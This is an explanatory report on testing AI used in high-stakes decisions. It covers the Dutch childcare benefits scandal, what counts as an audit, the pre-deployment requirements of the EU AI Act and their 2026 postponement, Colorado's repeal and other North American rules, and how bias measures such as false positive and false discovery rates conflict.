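# Audits, Bias Testing and Sandboxes Before AI Is Used in High-Stakes Decisions

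## High-stakes decisions and the idea of testing first

Employers, banks, hospitals, police forces, benefits offices and courts use artificial intelligence to help make decisions about individual people. A decision is high-stakes when it has a serious effect on someone's life, such as a decision about a job, a loan, a welfare payment, a diagnosis or a sentence. One proposal in AI governance is to test systems used in such decisions for bias and error before they influence real cases. Lawmakers have enacted parts of this proposal but have since postponed or repealed some of those provisions.

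The European Commission's web page *AI Act* notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes it difficult to judge whether someone unfairly lost out on a job or a public benefit. This is part of the reason for testing such systems before they are used. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classes many high-stakes uses of AI as high-risk. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit. The category also covers AI used as a safety part of a regulated product, for instance in robot-assisted surgery.

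### Systems, people and stages

The simplest kind of system is a statistical risk score. Its developers take past cases with known outcomes, work out which features tended to go with a bad outcome, and build a formula that scores each new case. A benefits office might use the score to pick claims for checking, and a judge might read it as the chance that a defendant will offend again. A ranking tool puts people in order, so that a recruiter with 500 applications reads perhaps the top 30. Language-model assistants use the same technology as chatbots to write text, such as a summary of a patient's file, a draft refusal letter, or a memo on earlier rulings. They are hard to test because a paragraph of advice is much harder to compare across groups of people than a score is.

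Any of these systems may advise an official, recruiter, doctor or judge, or make the decision itself. In practice the difference can be small. For example, a caseworker who receives a high score without reasons has little basis for disagreeing with it.

The law separates the provider, who builds or sells the system, from the deployer, who uses it to make decisions about people. A software firm that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the company that recruits with it is a deployer. A government agency that builds its own model is both. This distinction matters for testing because the provider usually has the code and training data, while the deployer has the real cases and knows their outcomes. An auditor checks the system against a stated criterion and can report that it fails. A regulator enforces the law. The person affected by the decision rarely has a say in which system is used,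 and may not know that one is being used.

An AI system normally goes through several stages. In design, developers choose what it should predict and which data it may use, and in training, they fit it to past cases. They then test it on other past cases they held back, where they already know the right answers and no one can be harmed. A live trial follows, with limited use on real cases, and can reveal things that old records cannot, such as how caseworkers react to a score. The organisation then deploys the system in full. Developers may keep retraining it on new cases, so the version in its third year can differ from the one that was tested. Some organisations have deployed such systems without any testing for bias or effectiveness, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

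### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The standard example of what can follow comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch state covers part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income households. The tax office pays in advance and adjusts the amount later, so a family may have to repay money even if it did nothing wrong. From 2011 politicians pressed for tougher action against benefit fraud, and in 2013 the tax office introduced what it called a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model and the enforcement policy interacted.

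The most detailed account of the model itself is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard that assigned points to each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Every month the office ran all applications through the scorecard, which gave each a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores, though the office also described the cut-off as every application above 0.8 plus the highest scores below it. Staff could not see which indicators had produced a score. While they checked an application, the office could hold back the family's payment and demand documents.

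One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, it was worth either 8 points or minus 1. The director of the benefits division told investigators that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the risk, although only a combination of indicators could produce a high score. Surviving records show the indicator in use from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax office says its use began in 2013. The office dropped it because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. By that reasoning, the office would have kept the indicator if it had still predicted errors well.

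The authority found that the tax office unlawfully kept records of dual nationality, but the model did not use them and counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport simply as Dutch. Press accounts often get this detail wrong, as when the Associated Press (2020) reported that the office had targeted people for holding double nationality. Staff also used nationality by hand, outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

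The policy that followed a manual check turned it into a disaster. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the office to stop all future payments and reclaim everything a family had received, easily tens of thousands of euros. If an alleged fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials labelled the case as deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, which barred the family from paying in instalments. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it an incentive to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was right. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and some families lost their homes.

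Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal, and that seems right. A test of the model before 2013 could easily have caught the citizenship indicator, because anyone with the scorecard could see it. The same test would not have changed the repayment rules. An impact assessment, a written forecast of whom a system could harm and how, might have gone further, because it must cover what happens to people after the system selects them. The tax office did not assess the risks to human rights before it began using the model.

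The number of parents who suffered is disputed. Journalists have often put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 35,000. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation from the Ministerie van Financiën, gives a higher official count of 43,753 recognised victims at the end of 2025, out of 69,577 applicants. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC disputed the official count. It concluded from seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without really being victims, as NL Times reported in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If NRC is right, the true figure is below 24,000.

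The responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, rejected the story in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Palmen argues that the surviving mail records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the matter would mean assessing every parent again, which Palmen refuses to do, so the number will probably stay uncertain. It is also a count of people whom the tax office treated unjustly in any of several ways, including stopping a benefit without looking at the individual case, so it does not show how many of them the model picked out.

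The model had run for about five years when the scandal became public in 2018. Four advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push families into serious debt, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman had found the tax office's approach disproportionately harsh. In April 2017 the data protection authority received a tip about nationality. The tax office answered that July that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director of the benefits division did not concede until April 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. By then the office had removed the citizenship indicator, eighteen months after the tip.

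A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) notes that the minister accepted the findings. A further fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Yet in its annual report for 2023, the authority warned that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, as Dutch News reported in *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

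### Direct discrimination, disparate impact and proxies

The law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, such as sex or ethnic origin, which are called protected characteristics. The most obvious way to break that rule is to treat someone worse because of the trait itself. Lawyers call this direct discrimination, and researchers often call it disparate treatment.

The Dutch citizenship indicator was of this type. A benefits system can sometimes have a legitimate reason to use nationality. A foreigner's right to Dutch childcare benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, and officials may need to know a person's nationality to check that. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model contained no indicator for lawful residence. It used citizenship purely to predict mistakes, and the authority found the unequal treatment not reasonably proportionate to that aim. The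 authority also recorded the minister's explanation that the indicator was included because earlier inspections had pointed to it. Bias often enters models this way. If inspectors look harder at one group, they record more of that group's mistakes, and a model trained on their records will rate the group as riskier.

Disparate impact is harder to spot, because the rule or tool treats everyone alike on its face but disadvantages one group in effect. The usual cause is a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected characteristic. Postal code is the standard example. Suppose a benefits office removes ethnicity from its data and checks every applicant from one district. Two ethnic groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 600 from the first group live in the district, compared with 200 from the second. The office will check three times as many people from the first group,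 even though its software doesn't use ethnicity. Income can work in the same way. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* describes welfare-fraud algorithms in Denmark and France that raise a person's risk for nationality or for low income. Unlike nationality, which is a direct criterion, low income looks neutral, and its effect on each group depends on how many of its members are poor.

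Deleting the protected characteristic therefore does not solve the problem. Ferrara (2026) calls this approach naive in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, because the remaining features still encode the trait indirectly. Removing the obvious proxies also has limited effect, since several harmless-looking features can together reveal the trait even if none does so alone. Amsterdam's later welfare model left out both nationality and postal code, but in its first test it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often.

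Some features that correlate with a protected characteristic are also relevant to the decision. If men and women in an applicant pool differ in education, a tool that scores education will rank them differently on average, and for some jobs education is a fair thing to score. A gap between groups is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tool is unfair. A tool can also be unfair without producing a gap. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals while individuals are still treated differently.

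Testing for disparate impact is also difficult in practice because the tester needs to know which group each person belongs to. An organisation cannot run the test if it has deleted this information, even with good intentions, and it needs a lawful reason to keep it. Part of the Dutch fine was for storing nationality data that the tax office did not need.

### Control before use and remedy after harm

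The law can step in at broadly two points. It can require checks before a system affects anyone: an audit, an impact assessment, or a period in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a new product under agreed conditions. Or it can let organisations deploy the systems they choose and act when something goes wrong, through complaints, lawsuits, fines and compensation.

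Requiring checks before use puts the work on the provider or deployer, who must do it for every system in the category, including the many that would never have hurt anyone. People who would have benefited from a good system wait longer for it. A test can also miss problems that the tester did not think to look for or that appear only later. The Dutch tax office regularly updated its model, adding and removing indicators, so a single examination in 2013 would have revealed little about the version running in 2018.

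Providing a remedy after harm avoids burdening harmless systems and addresses injuries that have actually happened, but it places more of the work on the people who were harmed. They have to know that a system played a part, find out enough to contest it, and hold out until someone decides the case. Dutch parents mostly could not do the first two, and the recovery programme is still running. The Ministerie van Financiën hopes to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027. Palmen concedes in a letter that the original committee for claims of additional damage would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue.

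The two approaches can coexist, and in Europe they already do to some extent. Discrimination and data protection law applied to the Dutch tax office the whole time it used the citizenship indicator. The European Commission wants to add controls before use because it considers such existing law insufficient for the particular problems of AI. The dispute is over how extensive the added controls should be, which systems they should cover, and who should do the testing.

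## What counts as an audit, and what laws require before deployment

Proposals for checks before deployment usually call for an audit. The word can mean anything from a consultant's spreadsheet to an investigation by a regulator with legal powers, so an audit requirement can be very weak. Lawmakers in Europe and North America have mostly required less than an independent examination.

### Five questions about any audit

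*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of whether something meets standards set in advance. The auditor's ability to report a failure matters most, and the value of that report depends on five things.

An external auditor has less reason to be lenient than the team that built the system, though one who hopes for the vendor's next contract still has some. Verma and colleagues note that the public has little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish them. But internal auditors can correct a system while developers are still building it, whereas an external auditor who arrives after deployment may find that harm has already spread.

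An audit needs a criterion specific enough for a system to fail, such as "Does it select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men?" or "Does it use nationality without a legal justification?" The question "Is it fair?" is too vague.

Audits differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With the fullest access, the auditor reads the code, the training data and the logs, and interviews the developers. An auditor does not always need to understand the model's inner workings. Records of who applied and who passed can show that a tool rejects one group more often, even if nobody can explain why it gave a particular applicant a low score.

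The consequences of failing an audit depend on who sees the report. If only the vendor sees it, the vendor can fix the problem or hide it. If the report is public, customers and courts can act on it, and a regulator that receives it may impose a fine or a ban.

By these measures, the Dutch data protection authority's investigation of the childcare benefits model was a strong audit that came years too late.

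Several other exercises resemble audits, and people often use the names loosely.

| | Who examines | Criterion | Access | Who sees the result | If the system does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Someone able to report failure, preferably an outsider | Stated in advance | From black-box to complete | Varies | Whatever the law or contract provides |
| Impact assessment | Usually the organisation that will use the system | A list of possible harms, with no pass or fail | The organisation's plans and the provider's documents | Managers, sometimes a regulator | The organisation may change its plans |
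| Benchmark test | Anyone who has the test questions | A score on a fixed set of tasks | Inputs and outputs | Often everyone | A lower ranking |
| Certificate | The body that issues it | A published standard | Often mainly documents | Customers see the certificate, seldom the findings | No certificate |
| Internal quality control | The developer's own staff | The company's targets | Complete | The company | Developers fix the fault or accept it |

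An auditor may run a benchmark, and a successful audit may end in a certificate. Of the three, a benchmark is the least reliable guide to how a system will perform in real decisions, because someone other than the organization using it chose the questions. A language model that does well on bar exam questions may still misstate the rulings of a particular tribunal.

### Some hard cases

An audit judges measurements against a standard. Suppose a vendor of hiring software pays an outside firm to calculate how often the tool selects men and women, then publishes the figures, but no law or contract sets a maximum acceptable gap. New York City's Local Law 144 requires something close to this and calls it a bias audit. The payment is a concern, but financial auditors also take fees from the companies they examine, and the lack of a standard matters more. The firm can report that women's selection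 rate is 60% of men's, but without a standard it has no basis for failing the tool, and readers must judge the figures themselves. The firm would be conducting an audit if it applied the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of disparate impact.

In a self-assessment backed by fines, the law sets the criterion and the assessor has complete access, but the company examines itself. The employees who would have to report a failure work for the people who want to sell the product. A tax return is similar. Taxpayers fill it in themselves, and most are reasonably honest because an inspector might check, but the audit begins only when the inspector arrives. The value of a self-assessment therefore depends heavily on how often inspectors arrive and what they find in the file.

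An investigation by campaigners can be an audit even if the company never agreed to it. The campaign group Global Witness found a large gender gap in who saw job advertisements on Facebook. Napolitano (2026) recounts in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that equality bodies in the Netherlands and France then ruled that Facebook's delivery of such ads was discriminatory. Global Witness had a clear criterion and could report failure, but it had no power to impose anything, and the official finding came from the equality bodies.

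### A recruitment tool under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies mainly on self-assessment. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes recruitment, so CV-ranking software sold to employers across Europe counts as high-risk.

The company has to meet the full set of requirements because its software profiles individuals by scoring applicants. The Act denies such systems an exemption that is open to others on the list, whose providers may declare that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the other lawmakers kept a simplified version, according to the law firm Cooley.

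It starts with risk management, under Article 9. The company identifies how its tool could foreseeably harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use and in likely misuse. The tool might rank qualified applicants from one ethnic group too low, or an employer might use it for jobs it wasn't built for. The company has to reduce these risks and test the tool before sale, using metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. It must repeat this process for as long as the tool is in use.

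The data rules are more specific, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives them as amended in July 2026. Suppose the company trained its tool on ten years of CVs, labelled by whether the employer hired the person. It must state what it assumes the data measure, in this case that the people hired were the best candidates. That assumption is doubtful if the employers used to prefer men. The company must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them and identify gaps in the data. It must pay special attention to cases where the system's outputs shape its future inputs. A recruitment tool has this problem because employers learn nothing about the applicants it screens out, so its next round of training data will contain only people it let through.

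The data must also be sufficiently representative and suit the place where employers will use the tool. Training on French CVs might not be enough for a tool sold in Poland. The Act gives providers a limited permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias. Article 10 does not set a numerical limit on differences between groups.

The company then writes technical documentation that shows how the tool meets each requirement, in enough detail for an authority to check, and builds the tool so that it keeps logs. Smaller firms may write a simplified version. Since 2026 this includes companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Anyone outside the company who examines the tool later will depend on this documentation. Verma and colleagues report that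 AI developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, and that poor records can hide demographic bias in the data.

Under the human oversight rules, the company must design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong and overrule it. This gives less protection to applicants the tool wrongly ranks low. A recruiter who reads only the top 30 of 500 applications can reject the top-ranked candidate, but will never see a good candidate ranked 200th.

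The tool must also be robust, secure and accurate enough for its purpose, and the company must state its accuracy in the instructions. A single overall figure can hide low accuracy for a smaller group. If a tool is correct for 90% of 900 men and 60% of 100 women, its overall accuracy is 87%.

The last step is the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the tool meets all these requirements. For a recruitment tool, the company follows a procedure the Act calls internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the text. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration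 of conformity, adds the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the tool.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the hiring tool at any point. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that the Act gives outside bodies no role in assessing hiring systems, although Verma and colleagues write that such bodies will evaluate them before deployment. The Act also requires no outside assessment of most other stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, including software that scores exams, credit or benefit claims and AI that helps judges research the law.

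### When an outside body must examine the system

The Act's outside assessors, called notified bodies, are independent organisations that member states designate. Among the uses in Annex III, they assess only biometric systems, which identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, sort people into categories by such features, or recognise emotions. A provider may assess its own biometric system if it has fully applied the official technical standards. It needs a notified body if the standards don't exist yet or if it has applied only part of them. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the public authority that supervises the market takes the notified body's place.

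AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed under the law for that product. If that law requires an outside assessor, the assessor also examines the AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards, and the 2026 amendments confirm that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option. Manufacturers must then also follow standards that cover all the AI requirements.

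The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other uses in Annex III without a new act of parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. The number of notified bodies is a reasonable concern, because the requirement would act as a temporary ban if every CV-ranking tool and exam scorer had to wait for an assessor that did not yet exist. But nobody can show how well self-assessment has worked for these systems until the rules apply and someone checks a good number of the files.

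A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the provider planned the changes and documented them at the first assessment. Requiring a new assessment addresses the problem with the Dutch model, which the tax office kept altering for years. But under the exception, a broad enough description of future retraining could cover many later versions.

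Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, can obtain a provider's documentation through the market supervisor, but only when they need it for their work.

Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system, and send the results to the market supervisor. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A city council that recruits with the CV tool would have to write one, while a supermarket chain using the same tool would not. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* dates the draft questionnaire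 to 16 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until 15 January 2027.

### The 2026 postponement

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment also starts in December 2027.

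Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards for complying with them were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce them. These are practical objections, and the amendments left the requirements for a recruitment tool largely intact. But the delay means no provider has to carry out the Act's bias examination for another sixteen months.

The European Union's rules do not cover a system that was already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The EU clarified in 2026 that this exemption applies to the type and model of a system, so a company that lawfully sells a single copy of its CV tool in October 2027 can still sell the same tool to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid redesigning afterwards. Software changes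 often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but that depends on what regulators count as a significant change. If they decide that retraining on new data is not one, a tool could stay exempt for many years.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must make them comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. This deadline seems to cover only systems already on the market, since it appears in the paragraph about those systems, although Cooley presents it as a general extension for the public sector. A benefits office that buys a newly launched scoring system in 2028 should therefore expect the ordinary rules to apply.

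### Technical standards and the draft on bias

The Act requires "appropriate measures" against bias but does not define "appropriate". European standards are meant to supply such details. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them jointly at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

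Only one such standard is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of a standard on quality management in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a company organises its work, so it gives no guidance on how to test a CV tool for bias. A draft on risk management, prEN 18228, has also been out for public comment. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes contributions from European trade unions, whose members will be subject to many workplace systems.

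The standards bodies opened prEN 18283, the draft on bias, for comment in October 2026. Its official scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, covers bias in the data and bias from the algorithm's design. It includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". This wording fits discrimination poorly, because the law forbids discrimination whether or not a company wants it.

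Under the draft, as Napolitano describes it, the provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it chooses a measure of bias and justifies the choice. It then sets its error tolerances before running any tests. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation. The provider must treat the system as unacceptable until the test results show otherwise. The draft requires testing of the data and the outputs, but only recommends testing the system's effects on people in the real world.

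For the CV tool, the company might decide in advance that women's selection rate may be at most 10% below men's. If the test shows a gap of 14%, the tool fails. This is better than choosing the limit after seeing the result, when a company would be tempted to set it at 15% so that the tool passes. But the company still picks the limit, and a competitor could pick 20% and justify it. The company can also choose a different measure of bias, and some measures will make the same tool look much better than others. How much the requirement to justify these choices restricts companies therefore depends on how strictly the authority reviews their justifications.

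Applicants will not get to see which measure the provider chose, what biases it found or what level of bias it considered acceptable. Napolitano objects that people have no right to know this in advance. Someone who suspects discrimination has to start without this information. A selection rate reveals little about the underlying formula, so a company would have a weak argument for withholding it, even if it could claim that publishing the thresholds would reveal how its product works.

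The timetable is also tight, so in October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When a draft skips the vote, they leave comments from the consultation for the next version of the standard. If the bias draft skips the vote, a good objection to its tolerances might not change the standard until after the first companies have relied on it.

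A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that private bodies were writing such consequential rules without enough openness. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of a standard before approving it, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

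### Colorado's repeal

In the United States, Colorado came closest to a general duty to check high-stakes AI for discrimination. Its 2024 act covered important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, health care and education. Developers and deployers would have had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. The act included duties to report to the state's attorney general, but it did not require an independent audit.

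Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Legislators first delayed it to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189. The new law removes all the duties just described, as the privacy organisation EPIC explains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Most of the remaining requirements concern information and appeals. An employer that uses a covered tool must tell applicants before the decision. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the tool's role. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to change the result. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's limitations, risks and training data. Both must keep records for three years, including which version of the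 tool was in use, according to the legal blog Byte Back.

Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A contract cannot shift liability for a discriminatory decision from one to the other. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

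Colorado has moved from controlling AI tools before use to providing remedies after harm. The new law gives rejected people a plain explanation within 30 days and a right to human review, which would have left most of the Dutch parents far better off. But it still depends on the rejected person to object. Someone who learns why a tool gave them a low score cannot tell from that whether it gives low scores to a whole group, and the law no longer requires anyone to check.

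DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) lists fraud prevention among the excluded uses, so a model like the Dutch one might well fall outside the law. Byte Back notes that legal services, which the 2024 act covered, are no longer among the regulated fields.

Byte Back and EPIC give compatible explanations for the repeal. Byte Back emphasises business complaints that the 2024 act was too broad, costly and uncertain, while EPIC emphasises politics. Polis had reservations from the start, and attempts to amend the law failed twice in 2025. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that parts of the act violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The Department of Justice then moved to join the case, and the Trump administration was already trying to override state AI laws. The lawsuit mainly targeted the provisions on algorithmic discrimination,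 which the replacement dropped before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful. Since the act never operated, there is no evidence on whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination.

### California, Washington and Canada

California's rules on automated decisions, part of its privacy regulations, also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's comparison, they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado's require only that the tool materially influence the decision. An employer whose recruiters read a tool's top 30 CVs and choose among them could plausibly be covered by Colorado's rules but not California's. California gives people a right to opt out of the automated process unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer. California's rules don't cover insurance or government benefits.

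Under California's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, a court hearing a rejected applicant's discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested its tool, how well it did so and what it did about the results. The regulations do not require a bias audit, but an employer that skips testing takes a legal risk, and one that finds a gap and ignores it may take a larger one.

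In April 2025, the White House budget office set testing rules for the federal government's own AI systems in a memorandum, M-25-21. The rules covered "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such systems before deployment and write an impact assessment. They had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's own chief AI officer could waive the requirements, so agencies were largely checking themselves.

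In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue under it. But bias audits mainly test for disparate impact, so an employer whose audit finds a large gap now has less reason to fear a federal investigation. This leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and the states.

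Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they put an automated decision system into use. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. Qualified experts must review systems at level two and above, and a person must make the final decision at levels three and four. Departments must also test their data for unintended bias before launch, and they publish the completed questionnaires. The score depends on the candour of the department that wants the system, since it answers the questions itself, but publication lets outsiders challenge implausible answers. These rules do not place the same duties on private employers.

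From 2028, Illinois will require companies that develop the most advanced AI models to undergo outside audits, and a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes a similar commitment. These audits mostly concern safety and security, so an auditor could confirm that a developer keeps a model under proper control without learning whether a CV tool built on that model treats men and women alike.

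## How bias is measured

To check a system for bias, an auditor calculates the same measure for each group and compares the results. The draft EU bias standard lets the provider choose the measure, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions even when all are calculated correctly.

### The error table

Suppose a benefits office uses a system that flags claims for investigation. A flagged claim is a true positive if it contains an error and a false positive if it is correct. An unflagged claim is a false negative if it contains an error and a true negative if it is correct.

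The office tests the system on 1,000 past claims from each of two groups, after inspectors have established which claims contain errors. Group A has 500 such claims and group B has 200. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, has an error) | 300 | 120 |
| False positives (flagged, correct) | 200 | 80 |
| False negatives (not flagged, has an error) | 200 | 80 |
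| True negatives (not flagged, correct) | 300 | 720 |

The usual measures all come from dividing some of these counts by others, and each of them answers a different complaint.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | The complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged claims ÷ all claims | 50% | 20% | "The office picks out people like me more often." |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ all correct claims | 40% | 10% | "My claim was correct, and I was still more likely to be flagged than an honest person in the other group." |
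| False negative rate | False negatives ÷ all claims with an error | 40% | 40% | Where a flag brings help, as in medicine: "I was ill, and the system was more likely to miss it." |
| False discovery rate | False positives ÷ all flagged claims | 40% | 40% | "A flag against one of us is wrong more often, but inspectors take it just as seriously." |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count false positives. The false positive rate divides them by the number of people whose claims were correct, and the false discovery rate divides them by the number of people the system flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, which is the false discovery rate. In this example, that mistake would make the gap between 40% and 10% disappear.

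The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. For flags it is 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4. But the ratio comes from hiring, where being selected is desirable. If the office counts the people it leaves alone as selected, the ratio is 50% divided by 80%, or about 0.63. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) points out that swapping the outcomes generally changes the result. The swap can turn a clear fail into a pass. If an office investigates 4% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio is 0.5 for investigations and 0.98 for being left alone.

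Many systems produce a score instead of a flag. A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the actual rate of true cases in each group. For example, among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% turn out to be true cases, whichever group they belong to. If a score lacks this property, people in one group can object that a 0.7 means something different for them, and an official who knows this has a reason to read the same score differently depending on the person's group.

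### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, compared false discovery rates and replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

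Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both descriptions were accurate, and that a tool which satisfied Northpointe's measure could not also have had equal error rates. The reason is an identity that holds for any table of this kind:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the system flags, which equals one minus the false negative rate.

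The identity follows from counting. A group of n people contains p × n true cases, and the system flags TPR × p × n of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false positives is TPR × p × n × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by (1 − p) × n, the number of people who are not true cases, gives the false positive rate, and n cancels out.

In the benefits example, the system finds 60% of true cases in each group and is right in 60% of its flags. The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10% for group B. The two calculations differ only in the base rate. Group A has more errors to find, so the system raises more flags there, including more false ones, and group A has only 500 honest claimants, compared with 800 in group B.

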